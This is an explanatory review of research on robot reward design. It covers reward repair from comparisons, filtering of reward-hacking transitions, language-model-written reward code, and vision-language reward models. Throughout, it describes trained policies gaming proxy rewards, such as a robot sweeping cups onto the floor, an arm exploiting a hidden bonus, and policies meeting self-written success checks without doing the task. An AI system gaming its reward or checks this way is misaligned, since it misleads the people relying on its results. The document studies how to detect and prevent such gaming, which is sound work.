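| Behaviour | Hand-written reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep everything onto the floor | 10 | −5 |
| Put all the cups in the sink | 8 | 8 |
| Rinse the cups and put them in the dishwasher | 6 | 10 |
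| Put one cup in the sink (reference policy) | 2 | 2 |

The first policy sweeps the cups onto the floor and receives a reward of 10. The reference receives only 2, but the judge prefers it. Raising the reference's reward above 10 would satisfy this comparison, but the robot would then learn to put away a single cup. Lowering the reward for sweeping below 2 also satisfies it, and the robot moves on to putting all the cups in the sink.

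The method favours lowering the reward of rejected trajectories over raising the reward of preferred ones. Its loss has three terms. The first is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on the repaired reward. The second applies to pairs that the original formula ranked correctly, and penalizes any correction to either trajectory. The third applies to pairs that the formula ranked wrongly, and penalizes corrections to the preferred trajectory only, so the change falls mainly on the rejected one. The second and third terms fade as comparisons that agree with the formula accumulate, which allows larger corrections if the formula was wrong in other ways.

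The table also shows how the method can get stuck. After the first repair, the judge prefers a sink full of cups to a single cup, and the formula ranks them the same way, so the comparisons don't lead the system to raise the reward for using the dishwasher. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give an abstract example of the same failure. They prove bounds on total regret for a version that explores further when necessary. That version is impractical for complex rewards, and they switched the extra exploration off in their experiments. For the version they tested, they prove that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference, assuming the judge makes no mistakes and compares every pair of trajectories.

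### How repair compared with learning from scratch

The four test environments came from the same line of work as Pan and colleagues' experiments:

| Environment | What the hand-written reward gets wrong | Resulting behaviour | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic restrictions | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns even when infections are low | 6,241 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment before health | Saves money at the patient's expense | 1,521 |
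| Highway traffic | Rewards average speed | Cars block the ramp | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | Counts tomatoes that only look watered | Agent stays at a sprinkler that makes them look watered | 361 |

None of these tasks involves a robot arm. The traffic task comes closest to robotics, since its policy controls the acceleration of simulated vehicles. Software, rather than people, made every choice based on the true reward, with the random errors that the Bradley-Terry formula implies.

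After two rounds, repair produced clearly better policies than any alternative in three of the environments. In the traffic environment, it matched a method that learned the whole reward from comparisons, although that method also had access to the reference policy's trajectories. By the end, repair matched or beat every alternative in every environment, and its policies outperformed their reference policies. Each result averages only three runs, but in every environment except traffic, repair's advantage over every alternative was statistically significant in at least one round.

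Learning from scratch was also erratic, and performance sometimes fell as comparisons accumulated. In the tomato world, the agent receives true reward only for its first visit to each tomato. After about 1,800 comparisons, the learned reward function rewarded it for being on any tomato's square, because trajectories that visited more of these squares had always been preferred, so the agent stayed on one square. The hand-written reward already covered this part of the task and needed correcting only around the sprinkler.

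The new loss and the method's way of choosing pairs both contributed. With only the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, the correction gave too much reward to whatever the reference policy did, as in the single-cup example. The new loss also did worse with other ways of choosing pairs, except in traffic. The quality of the reference policy mattered less, and even with a randomly initialized one, the method matched or beat the alternatives. The repaired rewards could still be overoptimized. In the insulin task, performance eventually deteriorated when the researchers trained a policy on the repaired reward for longer than usual.

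The best evidence for robots comes from a simpler method that Cao and colleagues published at about the same time. It also adds a learned correction to a hand-written reward, and it worked well on robotic manipulation tasks. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that it did poorly in their own environments. They suspect that the original rewards in the robot tasks already led to real progress, while those in their environments led the policy to useless behavior.

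Human judges would find the comparisons demanding. The researchers cut each 20-day simulated insulin record into three parts, so a judge would have to compare two records of nearly a week each. The number of trials is more manageable. The 361 comparisons in a traffic round require only 38 trajectories, because each of 19 from the current policy is paired with each of 19 from the reference. A robot could perform 38 short attempts in a day, though retraining the policy after every round would probably take longer unless a good simulator is available. The correction can also only penalize errors that appear in its inputs. These included detailed measurements in the simulators, but on a robot with one camera, the correction could not penalize a false grasp that looked real, however often the judge rejected it.

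### Simulated robots with faulty sensors

Opryshko and colleagues developed Modification-Considering Value Learning, which involves simulated robots. The method filters which experiences the policy can learn from, without using human comparisons or changing the reward. Each experience is a *transition*, made up of a state, an action, the reward received and the next state.

The system first uses transitions that contain no reward hacking to train a reward model and a network that estimates future return. When a new transition's reward differs noticeably from the prediction, the system trains two copies of the current policy, one with the new transition and one without it. It runs both copies forward and scores them with the existing reward model and return estimate. If the copy trained with the transition scores lower, the system discards the transition and resets the environment.

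Opryshko and colleagues tested this on three standard simulated robots after adding a false source of reward to each. A two-jointed arm had to reach a target, but could also collect 50 points by holding its tip in a small region for 15 consecutive steps, as if pressing a hidden button. A four-legged robot received a bonus for hitting the ground hard at speed, which imitates an overloaded accelerometer. A two-legged runner received a bonus for lowering its front end at speed, which imitates an optical sensor too close to the ground. Random movements rarely triggered these bonuses, so recordings of random behaviour were enough for the initial training.

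Suppose the arm finds the button. The reward model predicts almost no reward for that position, so the 50 points trigger a check. The copy trained on this transition moves to the button and stays there. The existing reward model still gives reward only for reaching the target, so this copy scores lower and the system rejects the transition.

Across ten runs per task, the method performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. Training took 1.8 times as long as usual for the arm, 3.0 times for the four-legged robot and 4.2 times for the runner.

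A simpler method froze the reward model after its initial training and let the policy learn from its predictions without checking transitions. On average, this also matched the agent trained on the true reward in all three robot tasks, although slightly more runs went badly. The clearest evidence that the checks help comes from a grid world, where the frozen model led to reward hacking and a sharp fall in true performance. In the simulated robot tasks, most of the protection seems to come from a reward model that had never learned the false bonus.

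The system would be difficult to move to a physical robot because, in the robot tasks, it scored the two copies by running them in the exact simulator. The researchers tried a learned simulator only in a simple grid world, and errors like those in Liu and colleagues' generated videos could distort the comparison. The checks also cannot catch a mistake that the reward model has already learned. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of a boat-racing game in which an agent circles to collect bonuses instead of finishing. If the reward model has learned to reward those bonuses, the system accepts the transitions that teach circling. The feeding robot's learned reward had the same kind of flaw from the start, so these checks would probably not have stopped the spoon from passing behind the patient's head.

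## Robot rewards written as code from a person's words

A language model can write the reward formula from an ordinary sentence, so the person making the request doesn't need to program. This could also save researchers work. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said their rewards were suboptimal. A generated formula has the usual weaknesses of a hand-written proxy. The model can also mistranslate the request, in which case better training improves the robot's performance on the wrong task.

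### Early searches for reward code

Eureka starts from a task description and the simulator's source code, with any existing reward removed. GPT-4 uses these to write 16 candidate rewards, and the system trains a policy on each. A *fitness function* that comes with the benchmark then scores the policies on the task itself, often by checking only whether the robot succeeded. The system gives GPT-4 the best candidate and a record of how the fitness score and each term of the reward changed during training, and GPT-4 writes 16 revisions. Each search lasted five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, so one task could require training up to 400 policies.

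Eureka's rewards did at least as well as expert-written rewards on 24 of 29 simulated tasks. The term-by-term record gives GPT-4 more information than a single score would, but it contains only numbers. If fitness depends only on where a box ends up, a robot that throws the box there scores as well as one that carries it. The record doesn't show the difference unless one of the reward terms measures it.

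*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses human comments instead. After each round of training, a person watches a video of the policy and says what is wrong, and GPT-4 rewrites the code. Before anyone commented, the code worked about as well as a reward written by an expert, or better, on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. On a harder task, stacking one cube on another, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to almost 100%. The researchers wrote those comments themselves, and comments helped less when the first version of the code was poor.

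Comments also revealed misunderstandings. A simulated four-legged robot learned to lie down with its torso the wrong way up, which the instruction "lie down" had not ruled out. A comment about the torso fixed this. Xie and colleagues describe another robot that opens a cabinet by pulling the edge of the door instead of the handle, which could damage the robot and the furniture. A check that tests only whether the door is open would count this as a success, but a person watching the video could object.

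*DrEureka* (2024), a follow-up to Eureka, extended the approach to physical robots. Policies trained in a simulator often fail on real hardware, so engineers vary friction, mass and other properties during training, a technique called *domain randomization*. In DrEureka, a language model designs both the reward and this variation. The researchers compared the results with two existing human designs, then used the method to train a four-legged robot to walk on a yoga ball, a task with no existing human design. According to *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), DrEureka showed that asking for safety in the prompt makes the generated rewards harder to hack. Even then, the code can reward safety only through quantities it measures.

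### From a remark to a trained policy

These methods usually keep the goal fixed while they improve the code. ROSETTA (Srivastava et al., ICLR 2026) lets people change the goal at every step. The researchers hired people online to watch videos of a simulated robot arm in five scenes and say what they wanted next. They collected 116 requests in 35 sequences, and in each sequence, every request after the first was a response to the policy produced from the previous request.

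In the first step, *grounding*, the language model GPT-4o restates the person's remark in terms of the scene. It receives images and object positions from the latest attempt, along with the earlier requests. In one sequence, a person asked whether the robot could start further back, and then said, "no, get it to the center." GPT-4o restated this as an instruction to push the ball to the centre of the target while still starting further back.

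GPT-4o then divides the task into stages with one outcome each. For "nestle the ball into the bin", one stage was to place the ball in a corner of the bin within a tight tolerance. A second model, o1-mini, turns the plan into code for a reward and a success condition. The reward for a later stage applies only after the robot has met that stage's prerequisites. For example, the robot might earn reward for moving a bottle towards a box only once it has grasped the bottle.

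Follow-up prompts instruct o1-mini to check its code for common mistakes, such as ignoring that an object's recorded position is its centre. One prompt instructs it to turn a request to go slowly into a fixed speed limit. A robot rewarded more for moving more slowly might stop altogether.

Each round of checks can produce a new version of the reward. The system trains up to three versions from each run of the pipeline and picks the most successful checkpoint of each. The person watches the resulting videos and chooses a favourite.

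The reward code has almost no access to what happened earlier in the attempt, so it can't express some simple requests. If a person asks the gripper to pause 2 cm above a ball and then continue down, the code can reward being 2 cm above the ball, but it can't check whether the pause has already happened. The most successful policies trained on this kind of request paused and never continued down. Srivastava and colleagues therefore told participants not to make requests that depended on the past.

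### What the three measures count

Srivastava and colleagues measured semantic match, trainability and satisfaction separately. Robotics experts rated *semantic match*, which is how faithfully each step preserved the meaning of the one before. The researchers measured trainability, which the paper calls *optimizability*, by how often a policy met the success condition in its own code. They measured satisfaction by asking the person who had made the request. The short tasks used continuous control of the arm, and the long ones used ready-made skills for picking, placing and pushing.

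| Measure | Short tasks (80 requests) | Long tasks (36 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Match between remark and grounded version | 95.7% | 80.0% |
| Match between grounded version and plan | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Match between plan and code | 84.6% | 82.9% |
| Combined semantic match | 78.1% | 78.6% |
| Average success rate of the best policy | 89.2% | 82.2% |
| Requests after which the person was more satisfied | 84.8% | 88.8% |
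| Satisfaction score (50 is neutral) | 76.4 | 92.4 |

The semantic figures are average ratings, so 78% does not mean that 78% of the rewards were correct. The combined figure multiplies the three ratings for each request. Multiplying the averages in the table would give 71% for short tasks and 60% for long ones. The reported figures are probably higher because they exclude requests the experts found hard to interpret, which are the most likely to go wrong.

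The satisfaction figures are also somewhat generous, because people chose the best of several videos before rating it, and the main question was whether it improved on the previous one. A robot could pass this test by getting closer to what the person wanted without fully doing it.

A more basic limitation is that a policy in ROSETTA can have a high success rate without doing what the person asked, because o1-mini writes the success condition as well as the reward. If a person asks for the red cube on top and the code requires the green one, a policy that always puts the green cube on top has a success rate of 100%. In Eureka, the fitness function comes from outside the generated code.

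Srivastava and colleagues found that when someone phrased a request unusually, the language model often ignored most of it and returned the previous reward almost unchanged. Training still went well because the old task was already learnable. Removing the grounding step made this failure more common. Without it, the share of context-dependent requests that left people more satisfied fell from 84.6% to 70%, although the policies still trained very well by their own success conditions.

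One person asked the robot to push a ball along the table to a spot beside a bin, instead of picking it up and placing it there. The policies with high success rates picked it up anyway, because the bonus for reaching the target outweighed the penalty for opening the gripper. The person preferred a policy that pushed the ball feebly and had a success rate of zero because it never reached the target. This person cared more about pushing than about the final position, but the request had not made that clear.

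In about a third of cases, people chose a policy that did not have the highest success rate. For about 90% of requests, at least one policy succeeded more than half the time, but only 73% of the policies people chose succeeded at least half the time.

A low success rate is still useful for finding coding errors. In one sequence, the code set the target for grasping an apple 10 cm too high. The robot learned the task anyway, thanks to a correct success condition and some luck. The next version of the code kept the mistake, and the robot never lowered its gripper far enough. Both the success rate and the satisfaction score were zero.

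ROSETTA did much better than Eureka and Text2Reward on requests that changed the task, but no better on those that only corrected the robot's performance. This is partly because the researchers gave each method a single round, while the two older methods normally improve their code over several rounds towards a fixed goal.

### A cup put down slowly but not gently

In an invented example, a person watches a robot place a cup on a table and says, "Put it down gently." The language model treats "gently" as "slowly" and writes a reward of 1 for a cup standing on the table, minus 0.5 if the gripper is moving faster than 0.06 m/s when the cup touches down.

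| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at contact | 0.05 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| Greatest force on the cup | 40 newtons | 2 newtons |
| Reward with the speed limit | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reward with a 10-newton force limit instead | 0.5 | 1 |

Training on the first reward favours policy A, which presses on the cup with roughly the weight of a 4 kg object, over policy B, which presses with about the weight of an apple. A slow-moving arm can still press hard, because it can keep pushing towards its target position after the cup has reached the table. This could happen if the code sets the target slightly too low.

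All three of ROSETTA's measures could miss this. If the success condition includes the speed limit, policy A always succeeds and policy B always fails. A person watching the video would see a slow, careful movement, because force is as hard to see as depth was for the judges of the 2017 gripper. An expert is more likely to notice that the code omits force. But if the grounding step changed "gently" to "slowly", the plan and the code can match the grounded request perfectly. The error then shows up only in the first of the three semantic ratings, and an expert might accept "slowly" as a fair reading.

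A force limit would fix the ranking, provided the simulator gives the code access to contact force and somebody realizes that the person meant force. More training cannot reveal the misunderstanding, because the speed-based reward has no term that would score policy B higher.

### Judging the behaviour on video

Lee and colleagues' Reward Design Agent adds video feedback to a reward search like Eureka's. GPT-5 divides an instruction into subtasks and writes several candidate rewards. The system trains a policy on each reward, then gives GPT-5 videos of the policy and a log of the reward terms. GPT-5 scores each subtask from 0 to 1, explains what went wrong, and revises the subtasks and the best reward. The search runs for five rounds.

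The final evaluation measures alignment with the instruction separately from task success. GPT-4.1 rates alignment in five videos of each policy, four times per video. The benchmark's own check determines success.

| Source of reward | Alignment, 12 tabletop tasks | Success, 12 tabletop tasks | Alignment, 4 humanoid tasks | Success, 4 humanoid tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
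| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| Human experts | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The difference between the two measures is clearest in a task where a simulated humanoid must stand behind a package, keep contact with it and push it to a target. Under Eureka's policy, the humanoid threw the package. Under an early policy from the Reward Design Agent, it leaned its torso on the package instead of using both hands. That policy succeeded every time by the benchmark's check but scored only 0.30 for alignment. GPT-5 detected the weak hand contact and changed the code so that the reward for moving the package depended on the hand with less contact, which meant the robot would earn nothing for moving it forward unless both hands touched it. After more rounds of revision, alignment reached 0.68 and the success rate stayed at 100%.

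Lee and colleagues also added the parts of their method to Eureka one at a time, testing them on the package task and on plugging in a charger. Analysing the videos helped most, raising average alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83.

This is good evidence that video helps find visible mistakes. However, neither measure used human raters, and both the search and the alignment score relied on OpenAI models, which may miss the same mistakes. The search keeps the reward whose videos GPT-5 scores highest, so it can also favour behaviour that only looks right to a vision-language model. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that these models have trouble with fine visual detail.

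In the invented example, the Reward Design Agent would probably catch a robot that threw the cup, but it might approve policy A. The logs could help it catch policy A if the code already included a term for force. If the code measured only speed, the placement would look gentle in both the video and the logs.

### Testing rewards as the policy improves

Whether a test of a reward is fair also depends on when it takes place. A policy that never reaches the cup, for example, gives no evidence about whether a speed limit or a force limit leads to gentler placement. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares candidate rewards at several points in training. At each point, the system copies the current policy and its training state, trains each copy briefly on a different reward, and scores all the copies with the same outside measure of success.

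The method ignores comparisons in which the winner changes between repetitions or wins by a negligible margin. If one reward clearly works best early on and another overtakes it later, training can switch between them. Otherwise, the method uses a single reward or falls back on a cautious default.

Wu and colleagues tested this mainly on a simulated cabinet-opening task. They had a dense reward that guided the robot's first steps and a task reward that reflected the goal more closely. These results average eight runs each:

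| Training schedule | Peak success | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward from the start | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| Task reward from the start, with extra training to match the cost of the comparisons | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Short warm-up on the dense reward, then the task reward | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Longer warm-up on the dense reward, then the task reward | 0.233 | 0.089 |

Extra training accounted for much of the improvement in peak success but none of the improvement in final success. Even the best schedule lost more than half its peak performance by the end. The peak results also varied widely between runs, and Wu and colleagues do not claim a general advantage.

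The rewards in the table were hand-designed. With one set of rewards written by a language model, the same short warm-up raised peak success from 0.211 to 0.639, but with another set it raised peak success from 0.145 to just 0.207. The warm-up was unnecessary on a ball-balancing task, where every schedule reached the maximum score. Every schedule failed on a cube-stacking task, so there was nothing to compare.

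RHYVE can therefore keep a developer from rejecting a good reward just because the policy is still too weak to benefit from it, and can show when an early reward has stopped being useful. But like Eureka, it depends on the outside measure. If that measure counts only cups left standing on the table, policies A and B tie, and the comparisons give no reason to prefer the force limit. Adding contact force to the measure would separate them, but a developer who knew to do that could also put a force limit in the reward.

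## Reward models that score robot video against an instruction

A vision-language reward model scores a robot's video against the instruction, so nobody has to write reward code for each task. The score is useful for training only if it is low both for a clumsy attempt and for a skilful attempt at the wrong task. Most recorded robot data contains few examples of either.

### Making failures out of successes

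Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million robot recordings, consists of demonstrations that carry out their instructions correctly. Lee and colleagues used it to train RoboReward, which scores a whole attempt from 1 to 5. Every demonstration is labeled 5, so a model that always output 5, regardless of the video or instruction, would fit these recordings perfectly.

Lee and colleagues turn recorded successes into lower-scoring examples by changing the instruction, which they call *counterfactual relabelling*. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove deserves a 5 for "put the pepper in the pot" and a 1 for cleaning the pot. It deserves partial credit for putting the pepper on a shelf, because the robot did move the pepper. The video is the same in all three examples, so only the instruction can explain the different scores. The method reverses an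 older technique, hindsight experience replay, which relabels failed attempts as successes at whatever the robot happened to do.

To relabel the videos, GPT-5 mini described each one and planned several ways it could fall short of a different command. A smaller model, Qwen3, then wrote one command for each score from 1 to 4, and GPT-5 mini rejected inconsistent ones. The researchers also cut successful videos short while keeping the original instruction, so that a video might end before the drawer was open. They added recordings from RoboArena, a project in which people test policies on one type of robot and score how far each attempt got. The dataset has 45,072 examples for training, 6,232 for validation and 2,831 for testing, and no original task description appears in more than one of these sets.

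The prompts may have produced too few examples of a robot handling the wrong object, which teach a reward model to check the object's identity. Commands for scores 3 and 4 had to keep the object from the original instruction. A command for score 1 could name a different object, but the final check tells GPT-5 mini to reject an example if the object in the command does not match the one in the video. GPT-5 mini could easily have rejected wrong-object examples under this rule. In the pepper example, the new commands change the destination or the whole task, and neither asks for a different vegetable in the pot.

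*CounterAlign* (2026) applies relabelling to individual actions. It pairs expert actions with mismatched instructions, learns a reward from the pairs, and uses that reward to train a policy offline. On LIBERO-PRO, a robustness benchmark, this made policies less sensitive to changes in object positions and in the task.

### The five-point score and the benchmark

RoboReward's scale applies to the state of the scene at the end of the attempt:

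| Score | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change relevant to the goal |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements missed |
| 4 | One minor requirement missed |
| 5 | Every requirement met |

Lee and colleagues chose a progress score over a success label after trying both on three simulated tasks, where policies trained on learned success labels did much worse. A five-level progress score worked about as well as a continuous one, and people can label it more consistently.

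The researchers fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, and compared them with 20 other models on the 2,831 test episodes, which cover 14 types of robot. They measured the average gap between a model's score and the correct one. For comparison, if all five scores were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2. These are some of the results:

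| Rank of 22 | Model | Error, whole benchmark | Error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| 2 | GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| 4 | RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| 7 | Qwen3-VL 8B without fine-tuning | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| 11 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| 22 | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

GPT-5 mini's second place is hard to interpret because the model had already checked and accepted the test labels. A person then verified every label, but could see GPT-5 mini's reasons for accepting it. RoboReward 8B's performance was uneven, with an error of 1.394 on recordings of a two-armed robot handling a towel. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

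Removing the synthetic failures from training raised the 4B model's overall error from 0.845 to 1.450, and removing only the shortened videos raised it to 1.075. On RoboArena, where the failures are real, removing the synthetic ones barely changed the error (0.806 with them, 0.797 without). Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena covers too few robots and scenes to teach a model about failure in general. But the failures in the rest of the benchmark were made by the same relabelling and shortening as those in the training data, so the overall improvement may partly reflect familiarity with that procedure.

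### Training robots on the scores

To test whether accurate scores lead to good policies, the researchers trained separate policies on the same three simulated tasks, using the original reward model and versions saved at different stages of fine-tuning. Reward accuracy on held-out videos correlated with policy performance at 0.83.

This result is much more encouraging than that of the feeding robot, whose reward model predicted held-out comparisons well but still produced a bad policy. The difference may be partly due to the wide range of reward models tested, from untuned to fully trained, which makes a correlation easier to find. The training method, DSRL, may also have helped. It keeps the original policy fixed and only learns to choose the random noise from which that policy generates movements, which leaves less freedom to discover strange behaviour than learning from scratch.

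The real-robot test used a small WidowX arm and two tasks that RoboReward had not seen in training. One was to move a toy monkey onto a yellow towel, and the other was to pull out a drawer. The alternative reward model was Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind had trained on robot data to judge progress, among other things. In a third condition, a person rewarded each success. Success rates come from 20 trials each:

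| Source of the reward | Monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward came within two trials of the human judge on the drawer. Lee and colleagues point out that the better model on the benchmark was also the better reward. With only two models, the two rankings would agree half the time by chance. Testing GPT-5 mini, which had nearly tied with RoboReward on the benchmark, would have been more informative.

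Gemini's mistakes were easy for a person to spot. It gave a score of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer shut and a 2 to one that opened it. It also gave a 5 when the gripper was still holding the monkey above the towel. Its description of the shut-drawer video correctly identified the drawer, the handle and a can of green beans in the background, but it also included the gripper closing around the handle and pulling, which had not happened. The model seems to have described how such a scene usually ends.

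### Learning from pairs of trajectories

Failed attempts are hard to label with a progress score. A frame halfway through a demonstration can be labelled as 50% progress, but a robot that carries a marker towards a holder and drops it has no obvious score. Ranking that attempt below a successful one is much easier. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a reward model on both progress labels and comparisons between trajectories.

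The dataset has over a million trajectories from 21 types of robot and from human hands. Software assembles the comparisons, so nobody has to judge them. Some pair a successful attempt at an instruction with a failed one. Others pair videos of two different tasks and give the model the instruction for one of them. The video that doesn't match the instruction is labeled the worse one, and its target progress is set to zero throughout. The rest pair a demonstration with a copy in which part of the video runs backwards, so the robot appears to undo its work.

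Robometer has one output that predicts which of two videos is better and separate outputs that estimate progress and success for each frame. Policy training uses only the progress and success estimates, whereas Christiano and colleagues turned comparisons into rewards with the Bradley-Terry formula. In Robometer, the comparisons affect the reward indirectly, by shaping the internal representation that all the outputs share. Liang and colleagues measured how well the scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts in new scenes, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. Training on progress alone gave 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts to the comparisons raised it to 0.64.

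Liang and colleagues also used Robometer and RoboReward 4B as rewards on a real robot. Training raised the policy's success rate from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward. They attribute the difference to RoboReward frequently giving its highest score, 5, for unrelated tasks, such as picking up the wrong object. The reward model also decided when an attempt was over, so a mistaken 5 rewarded picking up the wrong object and ended the attempt before the robot could reach for the right one.

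Robometer's training on mismatched instructions should help with this, but the two videos in a different-task pair usually come from different scenes. A model can therefore tell that a video of towel folding does not match "open the drawer" without learning to tell one drawer from another. A test by Luo and colleagues fits this explanation. They rescored stored videos of a robot opening drawers, changing only the instruction. "Pick up the cup" brought the average scores below 0.02, but naming the other drawer raised the scores when the robot had opened the drawer originally requested. They conclude that the training data would need to show the same action on different objects.

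### One video and two objects

The Agentic Reward System (*ARS*), from a research group at the appliance maker Midea, came with a benchmark for this problem, made up of 500 short simulated videos. In each video, a robot arm picks up one of two objects on a table and places it correctly. Each video is paired with the correct instruction and one that names the other object. The gripper never approaches the other object, so any progress a model reports under the wrong instruction is false.

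The benchmark uses three measures:

- **Value-order correlation** is the rank correlation between predicted progress and time under the correct instruction. It is 1 if progress rises throughout.
- **The false progress suppression ratio** is the share of the video's duration, under the wrong instruction, during which predicted progress does not rise.
- **The correct–mismatch progress gap** is the average final progress under the correct instruction minus the average highest progress under the wrong one.

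A perfect model would score 1 on all three measures. A model that ignored the instruction and only output how much of the video had elapsed would score 1 on the first measure and 0 on the other two.

The researchers tested four models trained to estimate progress: Robometer, R²VLM, SOLE-R1 and LRM. They also tested TOPReward, whose reward is the probability that an ordinary vision-language model assigns to the answer "true" when asked whether the robot has completed the task. They did not test RoboReward.

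| System | Value-order correlation | False progress suppression | Correct–mismatch gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.983 | 0.240 | 0.366 |
| R²VLM | 0.916 | 0.184 | −0.050 |
| LRM | 0.828 | 0.893 | 0.373 |
| SOLE-R1 | 0.902 | 0.361 | 0.266 |
| TOPReward (Qwen3-VL-32B) | 0.945 | 0.383 | 0.756 |
| Robometer, corrected by ARS | 0.988 | 0.915 | 0.891 |
| ARS (Qwen3.6-27B) | 0.995 | 0.918 | 0.904 |

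Robometer tracked progress almost perfectly in correct attempts, but under the wrong instruction its progress estimate still rose during 76% of the video. On average, R²VLM's highest score for the wrong object was slightly above its final score for the right one.

LRM's results show why the last two measures should be read together. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained it to rate later frames of a demonstration as further along, but did not include mismatched instructions, under which the same frames can show no progress. It still scored well on false progress suppression, probably because it reports progress in steps of 0.1 and its estimate often stays flat. If an estimate rises from 0 to 0.6 over 3 frames of a 30-frame video and stays flat for the rest, the suppression ratio is 0.9, even though the model has credited the robot with more than half the task for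 handling the wrong object.

ARS uses a general vision-language model with no reward training. One copy of the model selects which moments and parts of the image to inspect closely, then drafts a timeline of events. Another copy checks each event against the frames and then estimates progress. The same model given a single prompt achieved a gap of only 0.354, so the procedure matters as well as the model. The same researchers built the system and the benchmark, so an independent test would be valuable, especially on real video.

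ARS is slow and uses later frames to interpret earlier ones, so it suits recorded data better than live training. One test used 4,096 recordings of mixed quality from a set of long simulated tasks. A policy that copied all of them succeeded in 44.2% of trials. Copying only the stretches where estimated progress rose increased success to 57.9% with ARS's estimates and 46.8% with Robometer's. On a real screw-fastening task, adding recordings selected by ARS raised success from 58.0% to 72.0%.

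### Adding recorded failures

Developers can also record failures for the tasks they care about. Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (*The Right Kind of Wrong*, 2026) did this for five tasks, such as taking the lid off a pot and stacking cups. They collected failures in four ways: an operator guided the arm through a mistake, a policy attempted the task, a person made the mistakes by hand, or a simulator generated them. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Robometer on the failures from each method and used the copies to train policies on three of the tasks.

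Average success was 40% with the original Robometer and between 60% and 73.3% with the fine-tuned versions. Operator-guided failures, which take the most effort to collect, worked best, but the other kinds did nearly as well. More data sometimes made the reward model worse. With ten policy attempts per task, it ranked new attempts about as well as with five operator-guided recordings, but with twenty it did worse than the original Robometer. More data also meant longer training, so either could be the cause. In all of these runs, the reward combined the reward model's output with a person's judgement of success.

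Thiruvenkadam and colleagues also checked whether offline accuracy predicted policy success, using 15 combinations of reward model and task. Policy success had a correlation of 0.40 with accuracy at ranking attempts and 0.24 with accuracy at detecting success, both far below the 0.83 in the RoboReward simulations. With so few combinations, the 0.40 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.76. The offline measures identified the one badly broken reward but were much less useful for choosing among the better ones. The broken reward was the original Robometer on cup stacking, which estimated about 50% progress before any cup had moved, apparently because some cups were already stacked. Training with it cut success from 45% to 5%.

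In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that a reward can improve a policy without tracking progress faithfully, and that an accurate progress estimate can be unsuitable for controlling a robot.

### Selecting behaviour and optimizing against a score

How much a scoring error matters depends on how the score is used. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a review of about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour, separates scores used to select among existing attempts, as ARS did with its recordings, from scores that a policy optimizes. In selection, errors tend to average out because the attempts were produced without access to the score. Optimization searches for whatever scores highest, so a single rare kind of error can be enough to make the score unusable.

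In a hypothetical example, a robot makes 1,000 attempts to pick up an object. It picks up the right object in 300 of them, the wrong object in 20, and nothing in the rest. A reward model scores every attempt correctly except the 20 wrong-object attempts, which it gives a 5 instead of a 1. Its average error is 0.08, far lower than that of any model on the RoboReward benchmark. If a developer keeps only the attempts that scored 5, about 6% of them show the wrong object, which may do little harm. But if the policy is trained on the score, both objects earn the same reward. If the wrong one is nearer or easier to grasp, the robot could learn to pick it up in most attempts.

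Wan and colleagues propose a way to measure this. The developer scores the policy at the start and end of training, once with the reward model it trained on and once with a panel of other judges that played no part in the training. The result is the ratio

Δ_panel / Δ_proxy

where Δ_proxy is the rise in the training score and Δ_panel is the rise in the panel's score. If the average training score rises from 2.0 to 4.5 and the panel's rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the ratio is 0.5 / 2.5 = 0.2, so the panel confirms a fifth of the gain. A ratio of 1 means that the panel confirms all of it, and 0 means that it confirms none. If the ratio is negative, the panel considers the policy worse than before even though its training score went up. Wan and colleagues recommend reporting both differences as well, because the ratio becomes unstable when the training score has barely changed.

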